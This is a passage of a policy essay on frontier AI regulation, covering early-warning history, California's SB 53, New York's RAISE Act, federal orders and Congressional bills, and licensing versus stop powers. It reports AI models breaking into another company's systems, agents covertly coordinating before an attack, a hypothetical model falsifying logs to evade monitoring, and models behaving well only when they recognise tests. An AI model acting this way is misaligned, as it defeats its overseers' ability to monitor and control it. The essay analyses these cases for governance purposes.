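After his veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of AI policy. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence can come from modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as from observed harm. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. In an adversarial test, experts might try to make a model help with a cyberattack before criminals do.

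Bommasani was also first author on the 2024 essay, and the California report partly develops that side's position. It keeps the essay's emphasis on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. For example, a model that repeats a recipe from a public textbook adds little risk, but one that corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes may add much more.

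In two of the report's historical cases, companies knew more about their products' dangers than they told the public. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but one executive wrote that "doubt is our product," and the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies.

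The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. From 1966, cigarette packets had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that mild wording and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and they paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

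The warning was a process rule by Casper and colleagues' definition, like a nutrition label. Weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states, as Bommasani and colleagues describe, and Casper and colleagues do not discuss this downside. A modest AI disclosure law could have the same effect if it prevented states from passing stricter ones.

The oil industry's early evidence came from forecasts rather than victims. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute reported to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. The Stanford institute considered a 25% increase in carbon dioxide concentration by 2000 realistic. Bommasani and colleagues put the accuracy of ExxonMobil's later warming projections at 63% to 83%. The company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

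In 1980 the trade association published a booklet that promoted greater use of fossil fuels and played down the climate risk. Six months earlier, an engineer had told the association's internal task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

The 1968 forecast was for a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000, but measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii show a rise of about 14% over that period. The forecast was still right about the direction and the cause, which would have been enough to justify monitoring emissions and researching alternatives. Climate models are based on well-understood physics, whereas researchers have no comparable theory of how an AI model's abilities will develop. An AI simulation therefore deserves less confidence than a climate model did.

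Secrecy was only part of the problem in both cases. Outside scientists had published the link between smoking and cancer, and academic climate projections agreed with the companies' own. A doctor in 1954 could compare smokers with non-smokers without a tobacco company's permission. But outside researchers cannot study an AI model that a company uses only internally, and training a comparable one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Disclosure rules may therefore matter more for AI than they would have for cigarettes.

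Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share tobacco companies' motives, and they mention that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. Their cases are biased toward warnings that proved correct, such as those about smoking and global warming, because people remember them when governments ignored them. To judge how much to trust an early warning, one also needs to know how many such warnings were wrong.

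### How often early warnings are wrong

The European Environment Agency faced this problem with its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* reports. The first volume, in 2001, contained only cases in which authorities had ignored a real danger. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones.

Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume (2013). They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

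A case counted as a real false alarm if a government took regulatory action against a suspected risk and later research showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern leaf corn blight, a fungal disease of maize. The resulting harm was mainly economic, but the response to swine flu also caused some deaths.

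About a third of the 88 were real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a US government programme found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that had never led to regulation, or cases where a rule had reduced one risk and increased another. The unregulated alarms included the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which did real damage but which governments had not acted on.

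Hansen and Tickner go further than their numbers support when they conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Four of the 88 complaints by critics, or 5%, survived scrutiny, but that figure does not measure the share of precautionary rules that were mistaken. Estimating that share would require investigating a random sample of such rules.

The selection could bias the result either way. Critics probably chose cases they thought were especially weak, which would make false alarms look more common than they are. But they could list only cases that had attracted attention. If a government bans an obscure chemical, companies stop using it and researchers may have no reason to study it again, so nobody learns that the ban was unnecessary. The same would be true of an AI product that a company abandoned because of a new law.

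The share of false alarms also depends on how unsettled cases are counted. The clear cases are about 29 real risks and four false alarms, so false alarms make up 12% of them. If the roughly 29 unsettled risks had all been regulated and eventually proved harmless, the share would be 33 out of 62, or 53%.

*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) challenged even the cases that the 88-case review labelled as real risks. Responding to an earlier publication of the review, Cox objected that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by these criteria. The review is good evidence that many famous "scares" were not false alarms, but it does not reliably estimate how often early regulation is a mistake.

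### The evidence on AI by late 2026

Evidence for some AI harms no longer depends on forecasts. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's effects on cybersecurity. Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in their attacks, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that AI-generated child sexual abuse material was circulating more often. It also described severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true.

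The evidence on control changed quickly during the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. The summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies did not cause a permanent loss of control, but they proved that containment could fail outside an experiment. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had communicated with each other before the attack on Hugging Face.

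Evidence about AI and biological weapons consists of tests of what models can do. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a 2025 test. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. It is unclear how much the need for materials and practical skill still protects the public.

This record has overtaken some claims that there was no evidence, and weakened others:

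- Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". That is no longer true of cyberattacks.
- Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser at Stanford University, said that there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. The claim was already doubtful, given the tests of facial recognition that Brookings cited in 2020, and the UN panel reports growing evidence that badly designed systems contribute to discrimination.
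- Lofgren and her colleagues' statement about mass casualties is still literally correct, since no AI model is known to have caused any. It is a weaker argument against early rules than it was in 2024, because developers themselves now treat the danger as plausible enough to pay for safeguards.

The incident record is still a poor basis for calculating how common these harms are. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents, but a count of incidents doesn't show how often they occur relative to how much AI is used. If reports double while use of AI triples, reports relative to use fall by a third. If a new law makes companies report more, the count can rise even if AI becomes safer. Developers also discover many incidents in their own laboratories, and the UN panel notes that government experts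 mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Better reporting would fix some of these problems, but not all. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, because there is no past data to calibrate a prediction. The break-ins of 2026 provide some data on how often containment fails, but none on how often such a failure would lead to a catastrophe.

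## Rules that make developers disclose and test

Justifying disclosure and testing rules takes less evidence of harm than justifying bans, and several American states have started with these rules. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also includes Illinois among these states. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

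### Which developers the state laws cover

SB 53 bases a developer's duties on both computation and revenue. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

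Suppose a company, Marlow, starts training a model in early 2027. The main training run will take 8 × 10^25 operations. A later round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, will take another 3 × 10^25. Both count under the act, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes Marlow a frontier developer as soon as training begins. Its revenue in 2026 was $300 million, so it is not yet a large frontier developer.

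New York's law originally defined large developers by their spending instead of their revenue. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue test. A startup that had raised $2 billion and spent half of it on training, but sold nothing, would have been a large developer under the old test but would not be one under the new test.

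### What a developer must publish

Marlow must publish a transparency report by the day it releases its model. For a company of its size, the report only has to give basic facts that don't show whether the model is dangerous, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

In 2027 Marlow's revenue reaches $700 million, so in 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer. It must now write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

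- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

Marlow must explain in the framework how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must now also summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally.

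SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk or require an outside test, so Marlow decides how demanding its framework is. The state can fine Marlow for breaking the framework, which makes a vague promise legally safer than a precise one. Publication partly offsets this, since customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks. But Marlow can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

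### Incidents and whistleblowers

In March 2028, Marlow's engineers find that a model they use internally has been falsifying its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. Nobody had designed a test to provoke this behaviour, and it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This is a critical safety incident under both states' laws.

Marlow has 72 hours to report the incident to New York and 15 days to report it to California. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Marlow would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 gives the office no power to make Marlow stop using the model. Marlow's report is exempt from public records law, so the public will see only anonymised, combined information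 in an annual report, which the office must produce from 2027.

The other kinds of critical safety incident all require actual harm. They cover deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and the harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes about. If one of Marlow's agents instead escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, causing $40 million of damage but injuring nobody, Marlow might not have to report it.

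That gap became obvious after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the act but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). One fix would be to require developers to report every containment failure, whatever the damage, as the scientists' appeal of October 2026 proposed internationally.

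Marlow's managers might also decide to keep quiet about the falsified logs. SB 53 forbids them to punish an employee who tells the state attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, Marlow must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. As a large developer, Marlow must also let staff raise concerns anonymously within the company and give those who do monthly updates on its investigation.

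These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician who noticed the false logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act.

### How the two states differ

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York has already copied most of SB 53's definitions and disclosure duties, but its bill amending the RAISE Act also contains stricter reporting rules and a registration system (New York State Senate, 2026).

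| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | At least every two years, with a fee |
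| AI-specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Required outside audit | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Before Marlow may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must register by naming its major owners and its contacts for regulators and paying a share of the new office's costs. Although this resembles a licence, the act gives the office no grounds to refuse a company that files a complete statement and pays. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fee, which a company with $700 million of revenue could easily afford.

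New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. California's agency has no comparable power, so the legislature would have to amend the law if the reports proved uninformative.

The March amendments also weakened New York's law in some respects. The original act prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments removed that substantive rule, which left an act about transparency. They also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

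### Penalties and enforcement

If Marlow concealed the falsified logs from both states, it could face a $1 million penalty in each for a first violation. The two penalties together equal about one day of its revenue. They apply only to large frontier developers, so in 2027, when Marlow was smaller, it had a legal duty to report incidents but would not have faced a fine under either act for failing to report them. Marlow would probably worry more about an investigation or losing a major customer than about the fine.

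California's main enforcement effort so far arose from the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

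The public nuisance doctrine is much older than any AI law, and the lawsuit came after the harm. Disclosure duties can still help in such a case because they produce dated public statements that prosecutors can compare with what a company did. Private plaintiffs cannot collect the penalties in either act. A class action over the same break-in relies instead on a California computer-fraud law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

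### The federal review window

Both state laws could be temporary. Cooley noted that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let the federal government block a model, and President Trump has instead asked companies to cooperate.

On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model", a label based on capability instead of computation. The developer of a covered model may give government evaluators access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

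Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order does not create a waiting period, a licence or a government veto, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Marlow could decline to take part without penalty, or take part and release its model before the evaluators had finished, even if they had found serious problems. Its main reason to cooperate would be commercial, since banks and government agencies might prefer a model that federal experts had examined.

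Testing for a dangerous ability is more direct than counting operations, but Marlow cannot see the classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres that do not depend on money from AI developers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, though government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

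### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to introduce internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they worked, and set up a board committee to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

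The accord did not include any dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
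| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, convened an independent board committee to check compliance |

A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The controls, a direct response to the summer's break-ins, are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

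Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House did not announce any way to enforce it. A signatory that misses a deadline faces no fine and has no licence to lose, though the administration could criticise it publicly or support legislation. The accord does not cover Marlow, which did not sign it.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a signatory wrote the outside audit into its SB 53 framework and then cancelled the audit, California could fine the company for not following the framework. Falsely claiming that an audit took place could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

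### The government's own testing centre

Governments can test models themselves instead of relying on private auditors. The US Commerce Department has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) for this work. In November 2026, the Associated Press story *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the department.

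The White House has political reasons to care about the test results, since Trump has praised AI companies for their contribution to economic growth. The informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a result, but it might let officials delay an embarrassing finding about a favoured company or publicise one about a company that had criticised the president. Even if they never did, outsiders would have less reason to trust a favourable result. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the centre's independence into law and requiring it to publish its findings on a fixed schedule.

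### Thresholds that go out of date

The threshold stays at 10^26 operations while training becomes more efficient, so new models can fall below it even if they are as capable as older models that it covered. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, Marlow could match its 2027 model a year later with 4.4 × 10^25 operations. Marlow would still be a large frontier developer because it had trained a frontier model before. But the new model would not count as a frontier model, so Marlow could release it without a transparency report. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require them to.

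California's legislature anticipated that the definitions could become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold remains in force until the legislature changes it.

A law could instead lower the threshold automatically. At the same rate of progress, the threshold would have to fall to 4 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.6 × 10^25 after two. The law would then keep covering models of the same ability, but it would also cover more and more companies well behind the frontier. New York's original act had a narrower solution for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The act could cover models distilled from a frontier model even if they took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but the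 amendments removed that provision.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Any developer above a certain level of revenue or spending on AI would have to assess all its new general-purpose models, and any with dangerous abilities would face the stricter duties. A company would know in advance whether the law covered it, a criterion that SB 53 tells the Department of Technology to consider. But a small company with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model and remain exempt.

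### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The December deadline will create business for auditors, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from Marlow has a reason to overlook problems if it could lose next year's contract by reporting them.

A bill pending in New York would address part of this problem. According to its text in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, the bill would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework, whether its redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings. The verifier's pay could not depend on the result, and neither company could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by the state, which could bar the verifiers'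 staff from taking jobs at AI developers for a time.

Marlow would still choose its verifier and could replace it the next year. The verifier would also judge Marlow by Marlow's own framework, so a company with low standards could pass easily.

A stronger fix would be for the state to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants reduced their emissions. New York could collect the money in the same way as its registration fee. But AI auditors cannot yet measure danger as reliably as an inspector can measure smoke with a standard instrument.

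### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an honest auditor can get a misleading result. Suppose Marlow's model behaves dangerously in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, an auditor would expect to see two failures instead of 20.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, with the same files, tools and interruptions. They can also compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. If Marlow's monitoring caught only half of the failures in real tasks, it would still record a failure rate of 1%, five times the rate in the tests. That difference would show that something was wrong with the tests. Marlow could alert the state to it through its reports on internal use under SB 53, before the model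 reached customers, if it looked for the difference and described it honestly.

Monitoring real use is too risky when a single failure could be catastrophic. Testers can find out whether a model could help build a biological weapon by training it further to perform as well as possible on related but harmless tasks. This makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but reveals less about how it would behave outside tests.

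## Rules that let a government block, limit or pause AI

Under California's SB 53, a developer can publish a report describing a serious danger from a model and release the model on the same day. New York's regulator cannot refuse permission for a release either. Several bills proposed in Congress in 2026 would give the federal government the power to do so. Together, the bills use four instruments: licences, stop powers, limits on the pace of development, and moratoria.

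### Licences and stop powers

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so a model stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. The review delays every model, including harmless ones. The main risk is that the regulator blocks a safe model.

Under a stop power, a developer may release its model unless officials object and show that it is dangerous. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless an agency asks a court to stop them. A stop power causes little or no delay for most models, but a dangerous model can reach the public if the evidence against it is weak or arrives late. An order also cannot recall a model whose weights are already public.

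If the regulator is short of staff, a licence delays models, while a stop power lets some go on sale unexamined. Suppose five developers each finish four models a year, and the regulator can examine only 12 of the 20. Under a licence, the other eight are still waiting at the end of the year, and the regulator needs another eight months to examine them. Under a stop power, those eight are already on sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a pre-release requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the government's testing centre. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

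The US government has already stopped models without a law written for the purpose. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and a Republican colleague proposed a more direct power, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

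### What the burden of proof costs

Suppose developers propose 100 models over several years. Of these, 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous, but the regulator sees only the test results.

| | Tests indicate safety | Tests are inconclusive | Tests indicate danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe models** | 60 | 27 | 3 |
| **Dangerous models** | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A licensing regulator approves only the models in the first column, so it blocks 30 safe models and allows one dangerous model. A regulator with a stop power blocks only the models in the last column, so it blocks three safe models and allows five dangerous ones.

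Suppose also that a safe model is worth $2 billion a year to society, that a blocked model reaches the market a year late, and that a licence takes three months even for a model that passes. Licensing blocks 27 more safe models than the stop power does, which costs society 27 × $2 billion = $54 billion. It also delays the 60 safe models it approves by three months, which costs another 60 × $0.5 billion = $30 billion. For this $84 billion, licensing prevents the harm from four additional dangerous models, so it is the better system if those models would do more than $21 billion of harm each, on average.

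As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills in Congress, uses SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, including property damage of more than $1 billion (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In this example, accidents that did only $1 billion of damage would not justify licensing, but a pandemic easily would. Better tests would reduce the conflict. If every result were conclusive, both regulators would make the same decisions, and the only difference would be the three-month wait.

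### Pace limits and moratoria

A limit on pace applies before there is a finished model to approve. The regulator restricts how fast a developer's models may improve, or how much computing power or automated research the developer may use. Officials have to justify the limit, and the developer has to show that it has complied.

The delay grows over time. A developer that works at half speed is six months behind its original schedule after one year and two years behind after four. The limit slows safe and dangerous work alike. Because it only delays a dangerous model, a government would still need a way to block that model unless researchers used the extra time to make it safe.

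A moratorium stops an activity completely. If it has a fixed end date, supporters of restrictions again have to prove their case when it expires. If it lasts until people agree that the technology is safe, developers have to produce the evidence to persuade them. A moratorium blocks every safe model while it lasts, and a dangerous one can still be released afterwards if nobody has learned how to recognise it.

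In the example above, a six-month moratorium followed by a stop power would delay 87 safe models that the stop power alone would have let through, at a cost of $87 billion. If researchers used the six months to improve the tests so that none was inconclusive, the government would catch the same four additional dangerous models as a licensing regulator, at about the same cost. If they learned nothing, the same five dangerous models would still go on sale, six months later.

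### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive. It would have independent verification organisations assess developers but would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, summarised in Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. The revised bill keeps the power to block a model.

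Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff argued for early action by citing social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

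Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also limit the pace of development.

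The table compares the three bills with a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside evaluators that certify themselves |
| Condition for release | No objection from the government | Government approval | Compliance with federal standards and no objection from the government | No court order against it |
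| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Stronger state laws on frontier models | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Mostly overridden |

In June, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation praised their narrower July bill for overriding new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure while generally leaving states in charge of how people use AI.

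Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the July override had no end date and would take effect immediately, although the private auditing market would take years to develop. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still considering an override in September. Two days after that report, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory federal standards that states could exceed. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, they also asked for independent evaluations before both internal and external use.

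Keeping state laws can protect the public if the federal regulator makes a mistake or has too few staff, but it also means that a developer may have to meet several sets of rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If it had been law in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could have relied on it after OpenAI's model broke into its systems. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would punish a developer but not compensate its victims.

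Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the president signed the bill. A developer that replaced its best model every six months would release three new models in that time. The government needs some of this time to write standards and hire evaluators, but it could require developers to hand over their existing test results much sooner.

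None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft and the court test

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it convinced a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators.

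This stop power is weaker than the one in the FRONTIER Act. In the earlier example, tests indicated danger for five of the ten dangerous models. If the government could prove to a judge that the danger was imminent for only two of those five, developers could release the other eight dangerous models.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports criticisms of Anthropic's draft bill by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin points out that a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Calvin also thinks the bill would make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from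 suspending models over catastrophic risk.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits, because they would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models in response, so Congress would have to pass another law. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the July FRONTIER Act.

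Judicial review has a reasonable purpose, because a government that can halt a model on its own authority could use that power against a company it dislikes. The Commerce Department had already shut down two of Anthropic's models. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems.

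A law could protect companies from political abuse and still let the government block a dangerous model before a trial. For example, the department could block a model for 30 days on its own authority but need a judge's approval to block it for longer. A mistaken order would then cost the developer a month of sales, and a dangerous model would stay off the market during the court case.

### China's pre-release system

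China has checked public AI services before launch since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This process, which officials call a filing, works much like a licence, because a company cannot offer such a service to the public until the regulator accepts its application.

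A technical standard from February 2024 explains what the developer must test:

- **Training data.** Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

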